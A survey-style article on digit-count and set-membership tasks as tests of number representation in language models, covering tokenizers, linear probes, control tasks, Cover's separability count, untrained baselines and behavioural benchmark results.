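# Digit-Count and Set-Membership Tasks as Tests of Number Representation in Language Models

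## The two tasks and how activations are probed

A language model is a neural network trained to continue text, and it receives a number such as "4072" as a string of characters cut into pieces, with no quantity attached. Researchers want to know whether the network still forms something like a quantity or a set, and some have tested this with very simple tasks. Two of these tasks are counting the digits of an integer and deciding whether it belongs to a given small set. A researcher can ask the model these questions in words, or ignore its answers and train a small classifier, called a probe, on the values the network computes while it reads. Because the tasks are so easy, they can also serve as controls. If a model fails at long division but can still report how many digits the numbers have, it is probably not misreading them. Research on the two tasks has mostly developed separately.

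### Digit count

The digit count of a positive integer n is the number of digits in its ordinary decimal notation, without leading zeros. As a formula,

d(n) = ⌊log₁₀ n⌋ + 1,

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. The logarithm of 4072 is about 3.61, which rounds down to 3, so d(4072) = 4. To give the digit count of a number is thus to place it between two neighbouring powers of ten, here 1,000 and 10,000.

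Digit counting resembles two other tasks. *Number Cookbook* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of basic numerical skills, distinguishes "length", the digit count, from "count", the number of times a particular digit occurs. The length of 4072 is 4, while the count of the digit 7 in it is 1. The other similar task is counting the items in a list. The list 2, 3, 5, 7 has a cardinality of 4, equal to d(4072), but a model has to build up that total as it reads, whereas all the digits of a number may arrive in a single token.

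Magnitude, or the size of a number, is the hardest property to separate from digit count, because digit count is a coarse measure of magnitude. The two can be distinguished only near the powers of ten. For example, 999 and 1,000 are almost equal in size but have different digit counts, while 1,000 and 9,999 have the same digit count even though one is about ten times the other.

### Set membership

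In the membership task, the model must give the value of a function that is 1 if x belongs to a set S and 0 if it does not. With S = {2, 3, 5, 7}, the value is 1 for 5 and 0 for 4072. A system that matched digits instead of numbers would wrongly answer 1 for 4072, because the characters 2 and 7 both occur in it.

What a correct answer shows depends on how the model is given the set. A researcher may list the set in the prompt, as Hergert, Berend and colleagues (2025) did in *On the Brittleness of LLMs*, using sets of exactly four words or numbers and three types of query. For S = {2, 3, 5, 7}, a positive query would ask whether 5 is in the set. A "negative-member" query removes the element and asks whether 5 is in {2, 3, 7}, and a "negative-intruder" query introduces an element from outside the set, such as 8. They tested each query with the elements in every possible order, 24 orders for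 a set of four, because sets are unordered. The prompt contains everything needed for the answer, so the task tests comparison and requires no knowledge of numbers.

The same S can also be named "the primes below ten". If the prompt contains only the name, the model has to supply the members from training. Membership is much harder to determine for some named sets than for others. The last digit shows whether a number is odd, but no such shortcut exists for primes in general. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) covers the easier end of this range with probes that predict the remainder when n is divided by T, for n from 0 to 999. With T = 2, the probe predicts whether n belongs to the set of odd numbers.

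Finally, a set may exist only in the probe's labels. For example, a researcher might label the numbers in {14, 203, 377, 851} 1 and all others 0, without including the set in the prompt. Nothing in the model's training or prompt groups these four numbers together. A probe that identifies them does so by telling individual numbers apart, so its success is not evidence that the model represents the set. For this reason, researchers sometimes assign labels at random as a check on the probe.

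### Tokens, layers and activations

Before a model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each token with its index in that vocabulary. Llama 3, a family of open models from Meta, has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The model has a vector for each token in the vocabulary, a long list of numbers learned in training, and the network receives only these vectors, not the characters.

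The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector at every token position, partly through attention, which draws on the vectors at earlier positions. The largest Llama 3 model has 126 layers and vectors of 16,384 numbers. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. In these models, a position can't draw on later ones, so the last token of a number is the first position where an activation can reflect the whole number. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) therefore take their activations from that token.

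### The linear probe

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation x:

ŷ = wᵀx + b.

Training adjusts only the weights w and the constant b; the language model stays fixed. For digit count, one can round ŷ to the nearest whole number. For membership, a positive ŷ means "yes" and a negative ŷ means "no". With several classes, the probe has one weight vector per class and predicts the class with the largest sum.

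The choice between these versions can change the result. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave 800 three-digit additions to Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and probed each of its 26 layers for the first digit of the model's answer. They trained the probes on 70% of the items and tested them on the rest. The rounding probe did poorly at every layer. The probe with one weight vector per digit reached about 92% accuracy in the last layers, although it is also linear and used the same activations. A failed regression is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing from the activations.

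Training and test items are kept separate because a probe with thousands of weights can memorise its training data. Levy and Geva used the numbers 1 to 2,000, with 1,800 chosen at random for training and the other 200 for validation. This split suits their aim of recovering individual digits, but it would work badly for digit count, because only nine of the 2,000 numbers have one digit and a random 200 would contain about one of them. The problem is worse for a four-element set, since the test items may include no members at all. A researcher can instead put every number in several sentences and hold out some of the sentences, but then the probe may simply memorise which numbers were in the set.

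Accuracy, the share of test items that the probe labels correctly, can also be misleading. Nine in ten of the numbers from 1 to 9,999 have four digits, so a probe that always outputs 4 scores 90%. On the numbers from 0 to 999, a probe that always outputs "not in S" scores 99.6%. *Convergent Evolution* therefore reports Cohen's kappa, (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed accuracy and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is zero for both of these probes.

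For regressions the usual measure is R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²,

with ȳ the mean of the true values. Perfect predictions give 1, and a constant guess at the mean gives 0. On digit count a high R² is easy to get. Take test numbers spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 10,000, and a probe that recovers log₁₀ n perfectly and nothing else. If it outputs log₁₀ n + ½, its R² is about 0.93, and after rounding (halves upward) it gives the right digit count every time. So neither a high R² nor a high accuracy can show that a model represents digit count as something separate from magnitude. Only the activations close to a power of ten can bear on that.

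### Why the tokenizer matters

How much the model must compute in the digit-count task depends on how the tokenizer splits numbers. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) and *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) both describe a tokenizer with "split digits", which makes each digit a separate token. In these models, a number's digit count equals its token count.

Llama 3's splitting rule, by contrast, keeps runs of up to three digits together, as the documentation of PyTorch's *TikTokenTokenizer* shows. Such a run becomes a single token only if the vocabulary contains it. *TokEval* (2026), a comparison of tokenizers, includes some whose rule permits multi-digit runs but whose only number tokens are the ten single digits. Llama 3's vocabulary does contain multi-digit tokens. Levy and Geva report a token for every number from 0 to 999, and *Categorical Perception in Large Language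 Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) lists "9" as entry 24 and "10" as entry 605.

| Number | Digit count | log₁₀ | Gemma tokens | Llama 3 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 0.85 | 7 | 7 |
| 42 | 2 | 1.62 | 4, 2 | 42 |
| 980 | 3 | 2.99 | 9, 8, 0 | 980 |
| 4072 | 4 | 3.61 | 4, 0, 7, 2 | 407, 2 |

Llama 3 represents "10" as a single token with index 605, which doesn't indicate that the number has two digits. The digit counts of 7, 42 and 980 must therefore come from each token's learned vector, so a probe that recovers them has found information the model learned in training. The task is easier in Gemma, which gives each digit its own token. If the prompt contains only the number, the position of the last token gives the digit count, and a classifier could score perfectly by counting tokens, without any model.

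Longer numbers mix the two cases. When a token can hold up to c digits, an n-digit integer takes ⌈n/c⌉ tokens (n/c rounded up). *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024) states this rule formally. With c = 3, a two-token integer can have four, five or six digits, because one token holds three digits and the other holds one, two or three. Llama 3 splits numbers from the left, so any shorter token comes last. A tokenizer that groups from the right, as *TokEval* describes for one variant, would split 4072 into 4 and 072, with the shorter token first.

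In both Gemma and Llama 3, the last token of 4072 is "2", which has the same learned vector as the number 2 by itself. A probe on that vector before the first layer therefore can't tell the two numbers apart, because information about the earlier digits has to arrive through attention. Levy and Geva leave the earliest layers out of their averages for this reason. The information does arrive accurately in later activations. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025), probes on the last token's activation recovered the number's preceding token 99% of the time.

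Older tokenizers have no such order. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) show that the vocabulary of GPT-3's tokenizer (2020) was based on the frequency of character sequences, so 710 might have its own token while 711 did not. They also found that the way numbers are split into tokens affects models' answers. The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 added numbers of seven to nine digits correctly 75.6% of the time when they were split from the left, as is standard, and 97.8% of the time when commas forced splitting from the right. With the standard splitting, accuracy fell to 8.25% when the sum had more digits than either of the numbers added, so that its tokens no longer lined up with theirs.

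Probe results also vary with tokenization. In *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025), probes could decode all three digits of a three-digit sum in Llama 3, which has to produce them as one token. Gemma and Mistral produce one digit at a time. Just before they wrote the hundreds digit, only that digit was highly decodable, and accuracy for the units digit stayed below 24%. A difference between two models on a number task may therefore come from their tokenizers.

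### Decodable and used

A property is decodable if a probe can recover it from the activations, but the model uses it only if its own computation depends on it. A network may carry information that no later step uses. In Sun and colleagues' addition experiments, probes recovered the first digit of the correct sum from late layers with over 90% accuracy, even though the model had answered many of the items incorrectly. It seems unlikely that the probes were doing the addition themselves, a possibility they considered. Probes could already recover the digits of the two addends at layer 5, with 88% to 100% accuracy, but could not recover the sum until much later layers. The activations apparently contained partial, noisy information about the correct sum that the model did not fully use.

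To test whether a model uses information in its activations, researchers change the activations during a run (an intervention) and check whether the model's answer changes as predicted.

Cacioli's single-author preprint applies both methods to the boundary between one and two digits. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, a linear probe separated numbers below ten from the rest with perfect accuracy across the middle layers. This accuracy means little by itself, because the probe was trained on seventeen averaged activations, one for each number from 4 to 20, and in a space of thousands of dimensions a plane can almost always separate seventeen points however they are labeled. The intervention is more informative. Cacioli pushed the activations along the probe's direction while the model judged which of two numbers was larger. At layer 5, this changed the model's confidence, typically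 around 8 on the scale used, by 0.62, compared with 0.009 for random directions. At layer 16, where the probe was perfect, the change was 0.018. The model was almost never wrong about which number was larger, but it could not report whether a number had one digit or two. Because ten is also a threshold of size, the experiment does not establish whether the direction that mattered at layer 5 represents digit count or magnitude.

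## When a successful probe is evidence

A linear probe for a yes-or-no property divides the space of activations with a hyperplane, which is a point on a line, a line in a plane and a plane in three dimensions. Its success depends partly on the model and partly on geometry. Cacioli's probe had seventeen points to separate in thousands of dimensions, and there the geometry alone almost guaranteed success. Thomas Cover worked out the general case in 1965. Suppose that N points lie in d dimensions in general position, meaning that no hyperplane contains more than d of them. There are 2ᴺ ways to label the points "in" or "out", and a hyperplane can produce

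2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)]

of them, where C(N−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of N−1. Once d reaches N−1, the sum equals 2ᴺ and the probe can produce every labelling.

### The subsets of ten integers

Cover's formula is easy to check for one arrangement of the integers from 0 to 9. Write the labels in a row, so that {2, 3, 5, 7} becomes 0011010100. The first label and the gaps where the label changes determine the row, and there are nine gaps. Represent each integer n by the vector (n, n², …, nᵈ). A weighted sum of these numbers plus a constant is a polynomial of degree at most d. It can change sign at most d times, and we can choose the weights and constant to put those changes in any gaps. The number of possible rows is therefore 2, for the first label, times the number of ways to choose at most d of the nine gaps. This is Cover's formula for N = 10,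 and his theorem gives the same count for every other arrangement in general position.

| Dimensions | Subsets a hyperplane can pick out | Share of all 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2% |
| 2 | 92 | 9% |
| 3 | 260 | 25% |
| 4 | 512 | 50% |
| 6 | 932 | 91% |
| 9 | 1,024 | 100% |

In one dimension, the integers lie on a number line and the probe has a single threshold, so of the 210 four-element sets it can pick out only {0, 1, 2, 3} and {6, 7, 8, 9}. On the polynomial curve, the probe needs six dimensions to pick out {2, 3, 5, 7}, because the label changes at six of the gaps between consecutive integers. It needs all nine to pick out the odd numbers, because the label changes at every gap.

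The arrangement determines which sets are separable, but not how many. If a model had one coordinate that was high for odd numbers and low for even ones, a single threshold on it would pick out the odd numbers. A probe that succeeds in one or two dimensions is therefore some evidence of how the model arranges numbers. Success is very little evidence in the 4,096 dimensions of an activation in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, because there a hyperplane can pick out any of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets of a thousand integers in general position. Even with 8,194 points, half of all labellings would be separable.

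Cover's count includes separations that a probe may miss in practice because the gap between the two classes is tiny. But a probe that fits one set of four integers perfectly could have fitted any other four just as well.

### New contexts, new notations, new integers

Researchers usually guard against memorisation by testing a probe on held-out items, but an arbitrary set such as {14, 203, 377, 851} has no clear equivalent of a new item. Training on the other three members gives a probe no information about whether 851 belongs, so the researcher can only hold out new occurrences of the same four integers.

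Testing a probe on new sentences shows little, because the same token vectors enter the network each time. Changing the notation is a harder test, because "eight hundred and fifty-one" has no token in common with "851". A probe that works on both has detected something the model computes from either form. That would be a discovery about how the model represents 851, though not about the set.

For digit count and for rule-based sets, such as the odd numbers or the primes below 1,000, the researcher can hold out integers from the probe's training data. If a probe trained on other integers gives the right digit count for 980 in Llama 3, the learned vector for 980 must have something in common with those of other three-digit numbers. When the prompt lists the set, the researcher can also hold out whole sets. The number 5 is then a member in one prompt and a non-member in the next, so memorising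 the members doesn't help the probe.

Published number probes do not always go this far. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B*, Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the model sequences of numbers between 0 and 999 and trained regressions to recover the last number from its activation. They used 4,500 sequences for training and 500 for testing, and R² came close to 1 in the earlier layers. Although the test sequences were new, most of the numbers in them had appeared in training, since there are only a thousand, so the probe could have learned a value for each token separately. As a control, they tried to recover the last number from the activation at a much earlier position, and this failed. The control shows where in the sequence the information is, but it does not test whether the probe memorised the token values.

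### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. In their real task, a probe had to name the part of speech of each word in a sentence, using activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used it wherever the word occurred. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help with these labels, so the probe has to recognise each word and remember its label. They defined a probe's "selectivity" as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

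Their linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech, and their neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3%. On the control task the linear probe scored 71.2% and the network 92.8%, so their selectivities were 26.0 and 4.5 points. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the network's selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its part-of-speech accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the usual method of keeping such probes simple, did not reliably improve selectivity.

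A control task for digit count would assign each integer a random digit count, keeping each count as common as it really is. A control task for set membership would replace the set with a random one of the same size. Membership in an arbitrary set is therefore already a control task, and a high score on it measures the probe's capacity to memorise. For {2, 3, 5, 7} among the ten digits, a probe with thousands of dimensions can fit the real set and every random replacement perfectly. Selectivity, which is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task, is then zero whatever the model has learned about primes. Selectivity is informative only when there are too many integers, or too few dimensions, for the probe to fit any assignment of labels.

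Accuracy on the control task depends on the activations as well as the probe, although Hewitt and Liang intended the task to isolate the probe's contribution. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy fell substantially with all three probing methods tested when the model's weights were random.

The same random labels were harder to learn from an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang's own results went in the opposite direction. Their linear probe scored 75.7% on the control task with an untrained network that read ELMo's word vectors, 71.2% with ELMo's first layer and 65.2% with its second. On the real task, the three scores were within a point of each other. Hewitt and Liang concluded that probes on the second layer relied less on recognising individual words, which real-task accuracy alone would not have shown.

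### Learning the task or reading it off

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the question behind control tasks. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether a successful probe reveals structure in the activations or has merely learned the task, and Pimentel and colleagues called this a "false dichotomy". They treat probing as a way to estimate mutual information,

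I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activation. A probe's average error, measured as cross-entropy, is never smaller than H(T | R). Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a more accurate probe gives a tighter one. On this view researchers should use the best probe they can train, even if it is large and memorises well. Selecting for selectivity, they argued, favours probes that are bad at memorising, although memorisation is part of knowing a language.

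For a digit chosen at random from 0 to 9, the uncertainty about membership in {2, 3, 5, 7} is 0.971 bits. If the ten digits all produce different activations, the activation determines membership, so the mutual information is also 0.971 bits. This value is the same for all 210 sets of four digits, so it can't show that a model treats the primes differently from a random set. Pimentel and colleagues concluded more generally that, as long as different sentences never produce identical activations, the activations contain exactly as much information about the label as the sentences do, and a perfect probe gives no insight into the model. Models can still differ in how easily a probe extracts the information. Pimentel and colleagues urged researchers to define this "ease of extraction" rigorously, but did not attempt it.

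They proposed replacing the control task with a control function, which strips some information from the activation so that the researcher can measure how much information about the label is lost. Their function reduced each activation to the identity of its word. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. A probe on multilingual BERT, a language model from Google, left 0.23 bits of it, and a probe on fixed word vectors left 0.39. The context that BERT takes into account therefore removed a further 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the total. In six of the eleven languages they found no gain. The true gain cannot be negative, but some estimates were, because the two probes do not fit equally well. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) restates the error as the difference between the two probes' misfits, so the estimate is reliable when both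 fit about equally well.

When a number is a single token, the true gain is always zero for digit count and for membership in a fixed set, because the token already determines the answer. Later layers may make the answer easier to extract, but they can't add information about it.

### Does a disjoint split make control tasks unnecessary?

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) argue that control tasks are unsuited to experiments whose training and test data share no words. They trained a separate linear classifier for each letter to predict how many times that letter occurs in a word. A classifier that had only memorised the counts for the training words would be at chance on the test words, so memorisation can't explain success on them.

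Hewitt and Liang's analysis supports this. They noted that the highest possible score on a control task is the share of test items whose word also occurs in training, plus chance accuracy on the rest. If no test word occurs in training, that share is zero, so every probe's control score is chance and selectivity is just accuracy minus chance. Datta and colleagues go too far, however, when they write that Hewitt and Liang acknowledged this remedy as valid. In their 2019 paper, Hewitt and Liang only credited earlier work with "careful task design".

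The split also allows other shortcuts. Different words can end in the same token, so a probe that has learned how many times "s" occurs in a common ending can use that count on words it has never seen. Word length is also a clue, because long words contain more of most letters. With integers, holding out 4072 prevents a probe from memorising its label, but the probe may still infer the answer from the last digit or the number of tokens. Ruling out these shortcuts requires baseline probes that receive the input but nothing the model has learned.

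### Raw digits and untrained networks

Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026), in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, used two such baselines. She trained small transformers, the same general type of network as language models, on one step of the Collatz map T(n), which halves an even number and turns an odd number n into 3n + 1. The network read n one digit at a time, in base 8 for the probing experiments, and produced the digits of T(n). She trained linear classifiers on the activations of the encoder, the part of the network that reads the input, averaged over all positions. An input-only baseline applied the same classifiers to the raw digits, with one indicator for each digit value at each position. An untrained baseline applied them to an encoder with random weights. The integers used for probing were all new to the network. Classifiers trained on random labels scored at chance on every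 representation, as expected when the training and test sets don't overlap.

| Classifier input | Remainder of n divided by 16 | Carry out of the last digit | First digit of T(n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw digits | 100% | 100% | 60.7% |
| Random encoder | 100% | 100% | 85.2% |
| Trained encoder, step 2,000 | 100% | 100% | 93.9% |
| Trained encoder, step 160,000 | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |

The remainders can be read from the base-8 digits without training. The last digit is the remainder after division by 8, and adding 8 to it if the digit before it is odd gives the remainder after division by 16. A perfect score on the trained encoder is therefore no evidence of learning. The first digit of T(n) depends on several digits together, and here training clearly helps. The random encoder still reaches 85.2%, far above the raw digits, because it mixes the digits in many arbitrary ways, some of which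 happen to be useful. If she had compared the trained encoder only with the raw digits, she would have attributed a gain of 39 points to training instead of 14.

Pretrained language models show a similar pattern. Gomezjurado Gonzalez found that classifiers could recover the last base-8 digit perfectly from an untrained Pythia-160M, a small open model. For the remainder after division by 16 and the remainder of T(n) after division by 8, they scored between 73% and 94%, where guessing would give about 6% and 12%. After 1,000 steps of pretraining, both scores were 100%. Both were also 100% in the larger Pythia-1.4B before she fine-tuned it on the Collatz task, when the model got no answers right. She did not test an untrained Pythia-1.4B.

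Her study also suggests measuring ease of extraction by how many labelled examples a classifier needs. For the remainder after division by 8, the trained and random encoders needed about the same number. For the first digit of T(n), a few hundred labelled integers were enough on the trained encoder, and the random encoder did worse at every training-set size she tried. She also froze each encoder and trained a new output network on top of it. With 1,000 training integers, the new network answered 96% of held-out items correctly on the trained encoder and 27% on the random one. With 50,000, it passed 99% on both. A large training set can therefore hide the difference between a trained encoder and a random one. She used a single learning rate throughout, so the random encoder might do somewhat better under other settings.

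Digit count was not among her targets, but the same reasoning applies to it. In Gemma, a classifier can find the digit count from the raw digits alone, because it only has to count tokens. A probe on an untrained network should succeed too, because the activation at the last token includes a signal for its position. In Llama 3, however, each integer up to 999 is a single token, and an untrained network gives each of these tokens a random vector. A probe tested on held-out integers could then be no more accurate than always guessing the most common digit count. Success on the trained model would therefore be evidence that training had put digit count, or at least magnitude, into the vectors.

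Arbitrary sets need the untrained baseline most. For example, no linear classifier on the raw digits can pick out {014, 203, 377, 851}. As a group, the non-members 007, 271, 354 and 813 have the same digits in each position as the four members, so any such classifier gives the two groups the same total score, and the members can't all be above the threshold while these non-members are all below it. A probe on a trained model's activations can separate the set easily, but it could do so just as easily if each of the thousand numbers were assigned a random vector in 4,096 dimensions. Outperforming a probe on the raw digits is therefore not evidence that the model learned to represent the set.

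### When the format gives the answer away

Both baselines concern the number itself, but the rest of the prompt can also reveal the label. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied this with reasoning problems in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They gave Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, 250 problems from each of three benchmarks, one each for deduction, induction and abduction (inference to the best explanation). At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy on held-out problems. A second probe identified the benchmark, also with 100% accuracy. Each type of reasoning came from a single benchmark, so the two probes had learned to separate the same three groups of problems.

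Sahoo and colleagues then used a regression to remove the benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response from the activations. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%, and they concluded that format explained the whole separation. The drop is weaker evidence than it looks. The benchmark and the type of reasoning coincide exactly, so removing one also removes the other, and accuracy would have collapsed even if the model did represent types of reasoning. They partly concede this and suggest removing only the option count and the response length in future work. When they kept only the two benchmarks with four answer options, the probe was still nearly perfect, so the option count can't be the whole explanation. The experiment does establish that a perfect score can't count as evidence when every class comes from its own source.

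A membership experiment can easily have the same flaw. In the queries of Hergert and colleagues, the negative-member lists are one element shorter than the positive ones. This design is sensible for testing the models' answers, as they did, but a probe trained to distinguish the two kinds of item could score 100% from list length, without comparing any numbers. The negative-intruder items avoid this problem because they keep the list at four elements and change the number in the question. The researcher would also have to use each number equally often as a member and as an intruder, or the probe could learn which numbers usually get the answer "yes".

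## What models answer when asked directly

A behavioural test asks the model a question in words and scores only the written answer. It needs no access to activations, so researchers can run it on commercial models as well as open ones, and on millions of prompts.

### Asking for the digit count

Yang and colleagues pose their "length" task as an unfinished equation, such as "The total number of digits of 50404 =". They first instruct the model to return the answer directly as an integer, which keeps it from working in writing, and they allow no tools. The task covers integers and decimals but not fractions or scientific notation, for which the number of digits is not well defined. The decimal point doesn't count, so the length of 262.534 is 6, and a model that counted characters would answer 7.

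The numbers have up to 100 digits, with about 1,000 questions at each length, and only exact answers count as correct. Among the eight models tested, all from 2023 and 2024, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2 did well on short integers. Qwen2's accuracy then fell from almost 100% at up to ten digits to 50% at 11 to 20 digits, and to under 5% at both 21 to 60 and 61 to 100 digits. Guessing within either of the last two ranges would score 2.5%, because each has forty possible answers. Tokens that combine several digits are probably not the cause of the drop. According to Cacioli, the later Qwen2.5 reads every digit as a separate token. If Qwen2 does too, it received every digit separately and failed to count them.

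The "get digit" task asks for the digit at a given position, counting from 0 at the left. GPT-4o scored 20% on integers of 61 to 100 digits, compared with 10% for guessing. This score doesn't show that the task is easier than digit count, because the chance levels and the models tested differ. Both tasks require the model to keep track of positions in a long number, and accuracy on both falls as the number gets longer.

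Digit count also matters when a model picks the larger of two integers. If their lengths differ, it can pick the longer one without comparing digits. Yet models did better on pairs of equal length that began with the same digits. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models compare digit by digit and make poor use of length. This task doesn't require a model to state a digit count, so the weakness extends beyond putting the count into words.

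After training on 100,000 examples for each task and number length, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 matched or passed GPT-4o on several of the paper's tasks. But it improved little at understanding digits, the category that includes counting a number's digits.

### Newer models, with and without written reasoning

More recent benchmarks mostly test related tasks. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists picking out a given digit among its types of numerical task, but not digit count. It classes work on digits as procedural and magnitude comparison as representational. Digit count could be either, since a model may count the digits or infer how many there are from the number's size. *SyntaxBench* (2026) comes closest to testing both digit count and set membership. It asks for the length of a string and whether the string contains a given character, using English text and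 random strings of matching length, but not integers or sets of integers.

*CharBench* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 50.3% across models on character questions in general. Accuracy at counting a letter depended mainly on how often the letter occurred and less on how the tokenizer split the word. Accuracy at finding a letter's position depended most on the length of the token that contained it. Models may therefore fail at counting digits and at locating them for different reasons.

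Cacioli asked small open models to choose whether a number had "one digit" or "two digits", testing three wordings and both orders of the options. Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 could report the category, while Llama 3, Mistral and Phi-3.5 could not. The same models succeeded and failed at the boundary between two and three digits. Tokenizers don't explain the difference, because Mistral and Phi-3.5, like Gemma and Qwen, use one more token for 10 than for 9. The forced-choice format doesn't fully explain the failures either, since Llama 3 could compare two numbers in that format.

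A model that reasons in writing can write the number out digit by digit. *Thought Anchors* (2025), a study of which sentences matter in a model's reasoning, includes a trace in which the model works out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 needs. The model lists the sixes and correctly counts five digits. It then multiplies by four and gets 20, but the right answer is 19 because the leading 6 takes only three binary digits. Since the model counted the digits correctly, misreading the number is unlikely to have caused the error.

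*SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) measured the benefit of such reasoning on practical tasks. One task is to mask the digits of phone, bank-card and identity numbers, which requires the model to know how many characters each token holds. DeepSeek-V3, which answers without extended reasoning, masked 54% of the items exactly, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 masked 96%. GPT-4 scored 59% and GPT-5 scored 98%, although these two differ in much besides reasoning. OpenAI's o4-mini gives a cleaner comparison because the same model can run with a low or a high reasoning budget. Raising the budget increased its score from 86% to 88% on masking and from 14% to 38% on ciphers, so the gain varies a great deal by task. Reasoning can also take far more tokens. On one spelling and typing task, DeepSeek-V3 used 21 tokens on average and DeepSeek-R1 used 2,102.

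Without written reasoning, strong models still fail on very short inputs. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, measured the "zero-error horizon", the largest n for which a model correctly answers every instance of size n or less. The December 2025 version of GPT-5.2 had a horizon of 4 when asked whether a string of binary digits contains an odd or even number of 1s, because it got 11000 wrong. For balanced brackets, its horizon was 10 characters. When Sato tried the same kind of bracket string in the web interface in January 2026, the model often failed even with reasoning switched on.

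The result of an accuracy test can depend on how much weight the test gives each number length, a choice that a horizon avoids. On digit count, Qwen2 would score almost 100% in a test that stops at ten digits, but less than 20% in one that gives equal weight to every length up to 100. The horizon still depends on the wording of the request. In multiplication, Sato obtained horizons from 26 to 43 for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with five versions of the same request.

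Digit count should be trivial for a model with tools, since one line of code returns it for a number of any length. Sato grants that a calculator could make the horizon for multiplication infinite, but notes that a model may skip the call when the numbers look easy, or mishandle the result. A score with tools measures the model and its tools together, so it is no evidence about how the model represents numbers.

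### Set membership in 61 million prompts

Hergert and colleagues chose set membership because they thought it reasonable to expect perfect answers. They tested seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on 22 four-element sets. Ten sets were "complete", meaning that their four words make up a whole category, as the card suits do. To qualify, every model had to name the missing element of a set, whichever one the researchers removed and however they ordered the other three. Three more sets contained related words, such as fruits, and three contained unrelated words.

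The remaining six were sets of numbers. The related sets were arithmetic sequences, such as {100, 200, 300, 400}, and the unrelated sets had no evident pattern, such as {399, 690, 734, 847}. All these numbers have three digits, so digit count cannot distinguish members from non-members. Each number is also a single token in Llama 3's vocabulary, so the Llama models only had to find a matching token in a short list.

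Hergert and colleagues combined 3,024 queries with 2,880 prompt templates, which gave 8.7 million prompts per model. A third of the templates are in prose. They vary in their brackets and quotation marks, in their wording ("set" or "list", "include" or "contain"), and in whether the set or the element comes first. In the other templates, the model has to give the result of a few lines of Python. Half of these use Python's membership operator and half loop through the elements. Every prompt began with "Answer with a single word", so the models could not reason in writing.

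Average accuracy was 98.6%. The last column of the table below can be calculated from the other three columns and the number of queries of each type.

| Model | Accuracy | False "yes" to a removed member | False "yes" to an intruder | Share of errors that are a false "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 94.67% | 5.72% | 4.36% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.47% | 1.54% | 0.59% | 65% |
| Mistral-24B | 98.51% | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.2% |
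| Qwen2.5-32B | 99.89% | 0.13% | 0.00% | 22% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 98.83% | 0.59% | 0.19% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 99.47% | 0.03% | 0.04% | 2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.46% | 0.07% | 0.08% | 4% |

These accuracies imply about 844,000 errors, more than the 790,000 that Hergert and colleagues mention. The smallest model made over half of them. Larger models weren't always more accurate, since Qwen2.5-32B did better than both 70-billion-parameter Llamas. In every model except Llama-3.1-8B, most errors were failures to say "yes" when the element was in the list. About a tenth of all errors were answers that contained no clear yes or no.

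### Wording, order and relatedness

Small changes in wording affected each model differently. Some models did much better when the set came first, and others when the element did. No template in the simplest prose class was perfect on all seven models, and one was perfect on none. Its version for compass points reads, "Does the set [North, South, West, East] include the string North?" A few templates in the other classes were perfect on every query and every model. One of these lists the elements in one sentence and has the membership question in the next.

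The order of the elements also changed answers. Llama-3.3-70B correctly answered "no" when Hergert and colleagues asked whether the set (Hearts, Clubs, Spades) contains the character sequence East. It failed on this prompt:

> Does the set (Hearts, Spades, Clubs) contain the character sequence East?

The two prompts differ only in the order of the last two suits. Both list three suits, although by definition an intruder query removes no members from the set. The study's tally of queries suggests that intruder lists generally had three elements, like the lists with a member removed. If so, a probe could use list length as a shortcut on the intruder queries too.

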